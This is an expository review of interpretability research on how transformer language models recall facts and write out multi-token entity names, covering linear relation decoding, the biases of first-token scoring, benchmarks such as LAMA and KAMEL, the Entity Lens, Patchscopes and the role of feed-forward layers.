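Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from the enriched vector of a subject to the object. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the vector at the last subject token after an early or middle layer. Let o be the vector at the end of the prompt after the last layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, the layers in between compute some complicated function o = F(s). The researchers tested whether a much simpler function could replace it:

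o ≈ W s + b

Each relation has one matrix W and one vector b, which have to work for every subject.

They calculated W and b from the model instead of training them. Near an example subject sᵢ, a function is approximately linear, and its slope is the Jacobian Jᵢ, the matrix of derivatives of o with respect to s:

F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The slope is Jᵢ and the constant term is F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. Hernandez and colleagues averaged each over eight example subjects to get W and b.

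Suppose s and o were single numbers and there were only two examples. At s = 1, F is 3 with a slope of 2, and at s = 2, F is 5.5 with a slope of 3. The constants are 3 − 2 = 1 and 5.5 − 6 = −0.5. Averaging gives W = 2.5 and b = 0.25, so the prediction for a new subject with s = 3 is 2.5 × 3 + 0.25 = 7.75.

In practice, W was too small. For four relations they checked, the model's output changed about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between subjects as W predicted, so they multiplied W by a constant, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

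To measure faithfulness, they projected the real o and its approximation to the vocabulary and counted how often the top tokens matched for new subjects. They included only subjects for which the model's top token matched the start of the right answer.

### Which relations are linear

In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. It was 88% for the capitals of countries and 76% for athletes' sports, but only 7% for people's fathers and 6% for the chief executives of companies. None of the other linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried did better on chief executives, although GPT-J itself answered correctly for 69 companies. The linear approximation failed most clearly for relations whose answers were people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

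They also inverted the map. If the map describes what the model does, its inverse should give the change to Miles Davis's vector that switches the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". Such changes made the desired token the model's top prediction 81% of the time, averaged over relations, while the map's average faithfulness was 59%. The model therefore uses the information that the map extracts.

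The map can also find an answer that the model doesn't give. When a prompt contains the false claim that the capital of England is Oslo twice, GPT-J usually repeats "Oslo". Across 11,891 such prompts, the right token ranked first in only 2% of the model's predictions, but in 54% of cases when the map was applied at the last mention of the subject.

Linear decoding is compatible with a lookup in early feed-forward layers. When the researchers applied the method to the subject's embedding, before any layer had processed it, faithfulness was much lower. The early layers must therefore process the subject before a linear map can decode the answer, as they did for the athletes in Pythia.

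Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that linearity depends largely on the subject's vector rather than on the relation. On this view, capitals decode well because a country's vector already makes its capital prominent. They built a version of the Jacobian lens using only the prompt "{} is known for", filled in with the subject's name, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answers for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. The rankings correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although the lens had no information about the relation. In GPT-J the correlation was only 0.43. The number of training documents that mention the answer also correlated with faithfulness in OLMo, at 0.57, so familiar answers may be part of the explanation.

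### New York, New Orleans and Boston

The probability of a whole name is a product. For a name with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on,

P(name) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ given t₁) × …

Suppose a model has to name one of three cities. It gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Boston" 0.4. After "New", it is equally likely to continue with "York" or "Orleans".

| Name | First token | Rest of the name | Whole name |
|---|---|---|---|
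| New York | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| New Orleans | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

"New" is the most likely first token, but Boston is the most likely city. First-token scoring therefore marks the model wrong if the right answer is Boston and right if it is New York, even though the model gives New York no higher a probability than New Orleans and gives Boston a higher probability than either.

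Greedy decoding, which generates text by always taking the top token, also starts with "New" and never reaches "Boston". *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Greedy decoding gave the right answer 21.2% of the time on average. Sampling 1,000 answers per question and choosing the most probable complete answer raised accuracy only to 22.3%. Taking the top token at each step therefore lowered accuracy only slightly on these questions. The comparison doesn't measure how often a correct first token leads to a wrong name, because both figures count complete answers.

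Whole-name probabilities are also biased, in favor of shorter names, because each additional token can only lower the product. Some researchers therefore take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In one example from Gekhman and colleagues, this correction moved the wrong answer "BMW Group" above a correct one, "Volvo".

### Different answers with the same first token

Hernandez and colleagues recognised that shared first tokens could inflate their results and counted these tokens for each relation. The table compares some of these counts with faithfulness in GPT-J.

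| Relation | Different answers | Different first tokens, GPT-J | Different first tokens, LLaMA-13B | Faithfulness, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 24 | 24 | 24 | 88% |
| University a person attended | 69 | 37 | 35 | 64% |
| Birth year of a president | 15 | 9 | 1 | 54% |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 163 | 152 | 21% |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 380 | 307 | 14% |
| Father of a person | 968 | 400 | 377 | 7% |
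| Chief executive of a company | 287 | 208 | 194 | 6% |

Shared first tokens make agreement easier, so they can't explain why parents and chief executives scored so low. Headquarters also scored poorly, even though every answer had a different first token in GPT-J. This error doesn't affect the successful result for capitals either.

The result for universities is less secure. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo's top token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the dataset. A map that always output "University" would therefore agree with the model 59% of the time, which is also the faithfulness they measured for this relation. The fitted map may do something more specific, but we can't tell from this score.

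First-token scoring also affects which facts enter a study. GPT-J appeared to recall the fathers of about 206 of 991 people. But a model that outputs "John" is scored correct for every father called John, so some of these answers may be right by chance. Researchers would then be searching the model for facts it doesn't store.

Even when the model knows the fact, a first token shared by several possible answers makes a layer's role harder to interpret. A feed-forward layer that promotes "University" after any question about someone's education raises the score of the correct first token without distinguishing one person from another. Chughtai and colleagues found feed-forward layers in Pythia that promote a relation's possible answers regardless of the subject.

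### Tokenizers and alternative names

Tokenizers can create such overlaps even when the names themselves don't overlap. LLaMA-13B's tokenizer splits years into digits, so the birth year of every president in the dataset starts with the token "1". Hernandez and colleagues therefore left the two relations about years out of their LLaMA results.

Rohweder and colleagues ran into a similar problem with OLMo, whose tokenizer puts the space before a year in a separate token. Faithfulness for both relations was 100%, because the model and the linear map both predicted a space. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. With the uncorrected scores, the correlation between their lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. The same study includes three smaller errors:

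- The model writes São Paulo as "Sao", which starts with a different token, so a correct answer counts as wrong.
- "Delhi" counts as wrong because the expected answer is "New Delhi".
- The capital of Palau, Ngerulmud, starts with the token "N", so any prediction of a bare "N" counts as right.

According to Rohweder and colleagues, scoring the full continuation would fix all three problems. But "Delhi" would still fail an exact match unless the list of accepted answers included it. The list also needs alternative names, such as "USA" for the United States of America.

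Subjects can be ambiguous too. Rohweder and colleagues' lens gave the start of "whistleblowing" as its top reading for an actor called Rolf Thommessen, apparently because a law firm named Thommessen is known for that topic. A model may therefore retrieve a true fact about the wrong entity, and neither kind of answer scoring can distinguish this from retrieving nothing.

### Benchmarks with longer answers

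Researchers can avoid partial names by using only single-token objects. LAMA, an early benchmark of factual knowledge, did this because it was designed mainly for models like BERT that fill in a single blank. Its answers had to be single tokens in every tested model's vocabulary so that the models could be compared fairly.

This restriction favors facts with familiar answers. Only frequent words have their own token in every vocabulary, so LAMA's answers to questions about places are often countries or large cities and never small villages. Familiar answers are easier to learn and to guess. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) cites an earlier study in which always giving the most common answer from a separate training set scored 17.3% on LAMA.

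Kalo and Fichtel built KAMEL to include longer answers. They show the model a few solved examples, let it generate complete answers, and compare these with all the names the Wikidata database lists for each object. A question can have up to ten right answers. If a model names three of Natalie Portman's five languages and adds a wrong one, its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67.

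Recent models at the time reached an F1 score of 52.90% on LAMA but only 17.62% on KAMEL. The benchmarks differ in more than the length of their answers, so answer length may not explain the whole gap.

| | LAMA | KAMEL |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 41 | 234 |
| Average tokens per answer | 1 (2.87 with GPT-2's tokenizer) | 4.86 |
| Average accepted names per answer | 1 | 3.19 |
| Numbers as answers | No | Yes |

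KAMEL also draws its facts at random from a larger collection, so many of them concern obscure subjects. The models in this comparison had to generate several tokens for many LAMA answers too, because a single token in BERT's vocabulary may be several in GPT-2's. The drop therefore shows that results on short, frequent answers don't carry over to facts in general, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from generating longer names.

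### Recognising an answer without generating it

A model can also fail to generate a name that it would classify as correct. Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of measuring a model's factual knowledge. For each question, they collected the sampled answers, added the right one if it was missing, and scored every answer in three main ways. The first two scores were the probability that the model would generate the whole answer and the probability that it would output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The third came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states.

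They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. For the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones made eight pairs. Gemma-2-9B was most likely to generate "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. When answers were scored by the probability of the whole answer, the right one scored higher in three pairs, and in all three it was "Volvo". The right answer scored higher in five pairs when the model judged the answers, and in all eight when the probe scored them.

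Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher in relative terms than the best score from the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was right and the model gave the expected answer a probability below 1%.

Most studies of recall include only prompts that the model completes correctly, so they would exclude such facts. But the probe uses a hidden state computed after the model has processed the proposed answer. It can therefore show that the weights link "Volvo Buses" to the question, but not that the model could have retrieved the name from the question alone.

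In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this gap between generating and verifying a fact arises during training. They trained eight models, two from each of four families, on 150 invented facts, each stated in ten different sentences. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then asked the models to name the cure, and separately to say whether a proposed cure was right.

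In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At some points the models judged answers with accuracy well above the 50% expected by chance but could generate almost none of them. Verification is easier because the question supplies the name and the model only has to accept or reject it. When training continued on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

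Davidson and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models then generated the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct too. This is understandable, since the training data didn't mark the old answers as false, but it matters for experiments on editing. An edited model could pass CounterFact's main tests, which only compare the probabilities of the two objects, and still confirm the old fact when asked directly. The study used ordinary fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether ROME's edits have this problem.

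### Findings that depend on the first token

Several of the main results about feed-forward layers, including those from patching, attention knockout and Hochman and colleagues' search for paths, concern the prediction of one token. These results remain informative when one token identifies the answer, as with "Seattle". When the answer starts with "New" or "University", the same experiment may find the layers that produce a prefix shared by many names instead of those that select the right name.

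First-token scoring is safer for comparing layers than for estimating how many facts a model knows. All the layers in one trace are scored on the same token, so a badly chosen token doesn't automatically favour feed-forward layers over attention. It could still bias the comparison if one type of layer contributes more to the general category and the other more to the specific answer.

Evidence that early feed-forward layers enrich the subject depends less on the answer's first token, because the attributes rate doesn't require the answer to be among the related words. Choe and colleagues found that early attention is important in Qwen using their looser version of the measure, so requiring exact matches doesn't explain that result. But both versions start from prompts that the model completes correctly and read single tokens from the hidden state.

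The work on what keys respond to doesn't involve factual answers, and the toxicity experiment used an automatic classifier to judge whole continuations, so neither relies on first-token scoring. The hand-built layers also avoid it, because each answer has its own vector. They show that a feed-forward layer can store which city a landmark is in, but a model with no single token for that city still has to turn the stored answer into a sequence of tokens.

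## Generating the full name of an entity

Morand and colleagues tested how well a model can write out an entity's whole name, such as "Eiffel tower", from the hidden vector at the end of that name. They studied this separately from the recall of facts and scored it by exact match, so "Eiffel" alone or "Eiffel Bridge" would count as wrong.

### One vector and a trained prompt

The experiment uses two runs. In the first, the model reads an ordinary sentence containing "Eif", "fel" and "tower", and the researchers save the vector z at "tower" after a chosen layer. The second run starts with only z and a trained vector θ in place of token embeddings. θ prompts the model to write the name, and the model then generates text as usual.

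Morand and colleagues call θ a task vector. It does the job of a written instruction such as "repeat this name" and has as many entries as the residual stream, 2,560 in the model Phi-2. For a name with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, training minimises

loss(θ) = −Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | z, θ, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

If the model gives "Eif", "fel" and "tower" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the correct earlier tokens, their product is 0.36 and the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over many names and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each layer has its own task vector, but that vector is the same for every name, so θ cannot indicate which name to write.

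The names came from the labelled sentences in CoNLL-2003. The training set had 22,449 examples with 7,820 different names, and the test set had 11,120 examples with 2,521. Morand and colleagues tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from Microsoft's Phi family.

In a second version of the experiment, the model also received the original text before the two vectors. It could then copy the name, but it had to use z to identify which words to copy.

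### Names and arbitrary strings

The model might be able to write a name from its last vector only because it can reconstruct preceding tokens in general. To test this, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token strings from the same texts, each ending at the end of a word, and trained new task vectors for them. The table gives the best exact-match scores.

| What the model had to write | From the vector alone | With the original text |
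|---|---|---|
| Names | 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token strings | 9% | 19% |

The comparison slightly favours names, because 13% of them have only one token. Even if the model got all of those right, it must have written about 60% of the longer names correctly to reach 65% overall. The vector at the end of a name therefore often contains enough information for the model to write the whole name, which is rarely true for arbitrary strings.

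The 19% is more surprising, since the model only had to find a token in the text and copy it with the two tokens before it. Morand and colleagues conclude that models have specialised mechanisms for handling entities. The text may also help with names, because capital letters and grammar mark where a name begins, while a random string has no such markers.

The rise from 65% to 93% shows that the last token's vector often lacks part of the name. Morand and colleagues think this challenges the common assumption that this vector captures the full meaning of the entity. But their evidence is about names, and a model may be able to recall a person's sport from a vector that doesn't determine how to spell their name.

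### Which layers and which names

Vectors from the middle layers gave the best results. In early layers, the last token's vector has not yet gathered enough information from the rest of the name. In late layers, it may hold less about the name because the model is preparing to predict the next token.

How easily a name could be generated depended more on its frequency than on its length. Morand and colleagues counted how often each name appears in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and compared names of different lengths and frequencies. Frequent names were easier to generate even when they had several tokens, as if they were part of the vocabulary. It is much harder to generate "Mandelbrot" from the vector at its last token, "t", than to generate the single-token name "France".

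This result could arise because a model builds a more distinctive vector for a familiar name, or because it is better at writing a familiar name from an equally vague vector. Frequency would help in both cases.

In another test, the researchers started from random noise and optimised the input vector until the model generated a chosen name. This worked for almost any name of reasonable length, so one vector can hold enough information for a model to generate even a rare name. Models fail on rare names because they don't normally produce such a vector for them. Such a vector is rarely needed, because attention can usually copy the name from earlier in the text.

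### What the decoder can guess

The low score for random strings doesn't rule out guessing for names, because names are more predictable. A model with only the ending "tower" to work from might produce "Eiffel tower", but the ending of a random string gives no comparable clue to its start.

Morand and colleagues' results for Phi-2 suggest how much guessing contributes. The model wrote 33% of names correctly even from the embedding-table vector, which no layer had processed and which therefore contains nothing about the earlier tokens. Single-token names can account for at most 13 of those 33 percentage points, so the model must have guessed the beginning of the name in the other 20. With vectors from the best middle layer, the score rose to 64%. The 31-point increase is better evidence of what the layers add than the full 64%.

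They also averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a name. The average of the raw embeddings gave 51%, although it does not preserve the tokens' order, and in one error the model wrote "YALIT" for "ITALY". Averaged vectors generally worked better than the last token's vector from the same layer, which again suggests that the last token's vector doesn't keep the whole name. But the last token's vector from a middle layer beat the average of the raw embeddings by 13 points, so the layers do more than collect the name's tokens.

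The trained prompt lets the model use the vector, but it has too few entries to store thousands of names. Replacing θ with a random vector gave 0%. A task vector trained with the original text available gave 41% without the text, while one trained without the text gave 15% with it. The tasks with and without the text therefore overlap only partly.

The extra knowledge comes mainly from the model itself. After the two vectors enter, all its layers run again, and their weights can supply parts of the name that z does not contain. Testing invented names the model has never seen would show how much of the spelling z contains by itself. The difficulty with rare names suggests that z often contains little of it.

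### Rangoon, Yangon and John Molyneaux

Exact match accepts only the form of the name used in the original text. If the vector comes from "NYC" and the model writes "New York City", the answer counts as wrong. The score from the vector alone is therefore a lower bound on how often the model can name the entity in any form. This problem doesn't arise when the text is present, because the task is then to copy the given form.

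*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examines whether the vectors for different names of one entity form a cluster, separate from those of other entities. In five models, measures similar to precision and recall ranged from 0.66 to 0.9. This suggests why a model might switch between names. If the vectors for "NYC" and "New York City" are close together, a decoder could easily write one in place of the other.

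Morand and colleagues published 20 randomly chosen failures from Phi-2, including these:

| Original name | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon |
| Major | John Major |
| IGLS | GLIS |
| WARSAW | WAWRZAWA |
| John Langmore | John Molyneaux |
| Ole Einar Bjorndalen | Bjorn Dæhlie |

Only "Yangon" and "John Major" are clearly other names for the same entity. If 2 in 20 is typical, accepting alternative names would raise a score of 64% by about 4 points. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it suggests that the exact-match score is not far below the true figure on these data.

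The errors also show that writing a name requires three things. The vector has to identify the entity, which it failed to do for Bjorndalen, a Norwegian biathlete whom the model replaced with a Norwegian cross-country skier. The spelling has to be available, either in the vector or in the weights. With "GLIS", the model had the right letters but not their order. The model also has to produce the tokens in sequence without error. A failure at any of these points gives the same score of zero.

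Under first-token scoring, "John Molyneaux" would count as correct for John Langmore, but "Yangon" would still be wrong. This scoring tests whether the model has enough information to begin an answer. Generating the full name also requires the model to distinguish that answer from others with the same beginning and complete it.

The two tests also measure different stages of recall. Most first-token studies test recall of an object, such as "Seattle" for the Space Needle. Mention decoding tests whether the name "Space Needle" can be generated from the vector at the end of that name, so a high score doesn't show that the model can recall the tower's location.

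### From a landmark to its country

To connect names with facts, Morand and colleagues repeated Hernandez and colleagues' experiment on linear relations using whole names. For the relation between a landmark and its country, for example, they collected vectors for both and fitted a linear map from the landmark vectors to the country vectors. They used 50 examples, all facts that the model knew, and minimized the squared error rather than calculating the map from the model's derivatives. For a new landmark, they applied the map, combined the result with the task vector and let the model write the country's name.

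The model wrote the country's exact name for 74% of the test landmarks. This required distinguishing between countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, which first-token scoring might treat as the same. Results were similar for two other relations, from stars to their constellations and from people to their native languages.

The task is still fairly easy because many country names are short and common. The map for Phi-2 has over six million entries but was fitted on only 50 examples, so it might do well mainly on countries in those examples. The overall score doesn't show whether it works for other countries.

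Averaging the vectors of a name's tokens made the name easier to generate but the country harder to retrieve. Passing the vector through a trained linear layer intended to remove information about the surrounding text had the same effect. The best vector for generating a name is therefore not the best one for retrieving facts about the entity, so researchers studying recall cannot choose vectors by exact match on the name.

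### The City of Lights

With a trained task vector, researchers can apply the same method to any word in a text. Morand and colleagues call this the Entity Lens. It extends the logit lens from single tokens to whole names. In one example, they applied it to "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in Phi-2, which has 32 layers. These are the names it produced at the last three words:

| Layer | "Lights" | "iconic" | "landmark" |
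|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | City of Lights | iconic | iconic landmark |
| 11 | Paris, the City of Light | iconic | iconic landmark |
| 21 | City of Lights | iconic | landmark |
| 26 | Paris | Paris | landmark |
| 32 | Paris | Eiffel Tower's iconic | Eiffel Tower |

Paris never appears in the text, so the model must have linked the nickname to the city. Morand and colleagues also take the last column as a sign that the model retrieves the Eiffel Tower while processing "landmark".

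The word "Tower" appears only after the final layer, when the vector's main role is to predict the next token. At "iconic", the logit lens output from the same layer is "E", probably the start of "Eiffel". The Entity Lens may therefore be showing a name that the model is about to generate rather than the meaning of the word it has just processed.

The lens also produces names from vectors that contain none. For example, it produced "U.S. News & World Report" from the embedding of "The". When the model was given the text "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", the lens produced "Mandelbrot" at "latter". Morand and colleagues see this as evidence that the model resolves the reference correctly. However, the lens also produces "Mandelbrot" from the raw embedding of "latter", which contains no information about either man, and from the raw embeddings of "the" and "and". The name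 probably comes from the text that the model receives along with the vector.

### Descriptions from Patchscopes

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) decoded hidden vectors without a trained prompt. They inserted a vector from one prompt into another, which was written to make the model express what the vector contains. To study names, they used a prompt with three examples of an entity followed by its description, then a placeholder whose vector they replaced. The replacement vectors came from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales".

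| Layer | Content of the description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title of female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | A title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The vector seems to incorporate more of the name as it passes through the layers. Across 200 popular and 200 rare entities, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that their method may cause the decline. When they insert a vector at a later layer, the placeholder's original vectors remain in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to them. The rare entities had much lower scores.

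Patchscopes can also extract a fact about an entity. On GPT-J, using data from Hernandez and colleagues, prompts for a company's chief executive produced the right name 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a trained linear probe. This suggests that a linear method can miss information that the model's own layers can use. But the test was lenient, because it counted an answer as right if the name appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one choice of the layer that received the vector.

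Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. A vector might only identify a company, and the new prompt could then make the model retrieve the name of its chief executive. In the example about Diana, the description included the years of her birth and death, which the model could have added once the vector had identified her.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests a related problem by giving the describing model the original text instead of the hidden vectors. For some tasks, the vectors seemed to add nothing that the model couldn't get from the text. A good description is therefore weak evidence about what a vector contains unless researchers also know how well the model does without the vector.

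The choice of prompt also matters. Using Patchscopes, Hochman and colleagues found that LLaMA could often retrieve an attribute from vectors that didn't yield the entity's name. A trained prompt might have recovered more of those names, although Morand and colleagues tested different models and names.

### Predicting "York" before "New"

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested whether a model encodes the later tokens of a name before it writes the first one. For example, when GPT-J reads "Madison Square Garden is located in", it uses the vector at "in" to predict the next token, "New". They tested whether that vector also encodes "York".

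They inserted the vector at the end of an unrelated prompt and measured how well the model predicted the tokens that followed in the original run. Ordinary prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" worked poorly. With a trained prompt of ten vectors, the model predicted the second token correctly in more than 48% of cases at the best layer, which was near the middle. A baseline that used only the previous token was correct in 20.1% of cases.

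The comparison matters because Pal and colleagues supply the correct first token before testing the second, and even a simple table of word pairs might suggest "York" after "New". The trained prompt's higher score shows that the vector at "in" contributes information beyond such word pairs. This test is still easier than exact match, in which the model has to continue from its own tokens and one mistake makes the whole name wrong.

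Pal and colleagues also used ordinary text and included only cases where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. When the model's confidence in that next token was below 30%, the prompt recovered the second token 26% of the time, compared with 95% when confidence was above 90%. The average therefore includes many easy continuations and does not measure how often GPT-J plans a full name.

### Erased tokens and an inner lexicon

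The vector at "Wars" may represent *Star Wars* without containing a copy of "Star" that a linear probe can reliably recover. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to recover nearby tokens from a hidden state in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers. But their accuracy dropped sharply in those layers at the last token of a CounterFact subject, and also at the end of ordinary words with several tokens, such as "northeastern".

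Feucht and colleagues interpret the loss as a sign that the model replaces separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. They used the size of the drop to search for other such units. In Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they found with Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8b. The search also missed nearly all such words and names in the text, so erasure is not a reliable way to list what a model treats as a unit.

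Their result helps explain how Morand and colleagues' vectors could work. A vector can still identify *Star Wars* after losing a readable copy of "Star", and the model's weights can then supply the spelling. But the probes were linear, so they might have missed tokens that remain in a form only the model's later layers can use.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether the vector of a word's last token can represent the whole word. The researchers inserted this vector into a prompt asking Llama2-7B to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the full word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the full word. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that models have an inner lexicon of words beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary, and that some words may be missing from it.

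No part of their repetition prompt was trained on these words. A model can therefore write a multi-token word from one vector without a task vector, so Morand and colleagues are less likely to have created this ability through training. As with names, the model may still have guessed some words from incomplete information.

### The role of feed-forward layers

In an appendix, Morand and colleagues test how the layers build the vector for a name by setting the output of one attention or feed-forward block to zero and comparing the resulting vector with the original. Zeroing any single block outside the first layer had no noticeable effect. They conclude that the model builds the vector gradually and that no layer clearly completes it.

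This experiment does not isolate the role of feed-forward layers. When Geva and colleagues removed ten feed-forward outputs together, the number of related words at the subject fell sharply, so several layers may jointly do something that doesn't depend on any single one. The appendix also measures how similar the vectors are but doesn't test whether the model can still write the name, and a small change in the vector could turn one athlete's name into another's.

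Feucht and colleagues did not test feed-forward layers separately either. They probed the whole hidden state, so the erasure could come from attention, feed-forward layers or both.

Kaplan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They misspelled common words so that the tokenizer split them, then projected each feed-forward output at the last token onto the input embeddings. In 70% of cases, the original word was the closest match in at least one layer. It usually appeared in the feed-forward output a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream.

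They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the full word, in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random feed-forward outputs had little effect. Some of this fall is automatic, because they used the same kind of projection to choose the outputs and to measure the result.

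A test on capitals avoids this problem. They split the names of countries into two tokens and asked Llama2-7B for the capital.

| Feed-forward outputs removed | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Random outputs | 74% |
| Outputs that matched the country's name | 41% |

Feed-forward layers thus help the model recognise the country, and recall gets worse without this help. The removed outputs matched the country rather than its capital, so the experiment doesn't show that these layers store the capital. Each country's name was also a single token before the researchers split it, which may make it easier to reconstruct than names that always take several tokens.

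*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes the first step in more detail for English words in twelve models. In layer 1, a few attention heads bring a weak signal from the preceding token to the last one, and the feed-forward part of the layer combines it with the last token's vector. Attention and the feed-forward part had the same roles in words of two to six tokens, with the tokens in between passing the signal along. The process took the first 6% to 30% of the layers, depending on how the model encodes positions.

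These experiments concern how a model reads a word or name. To write one, the model must do the reverse and turn a representation of the whole into separate tokens. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons in late layers apparently suited to this, such as one that might fire on "st" and promote "rag" to help write "straggler". The model in Morand and colleagues' experiment must perform this step every time it writes a name, but they did not remove any feed-forward layers while it was writing.
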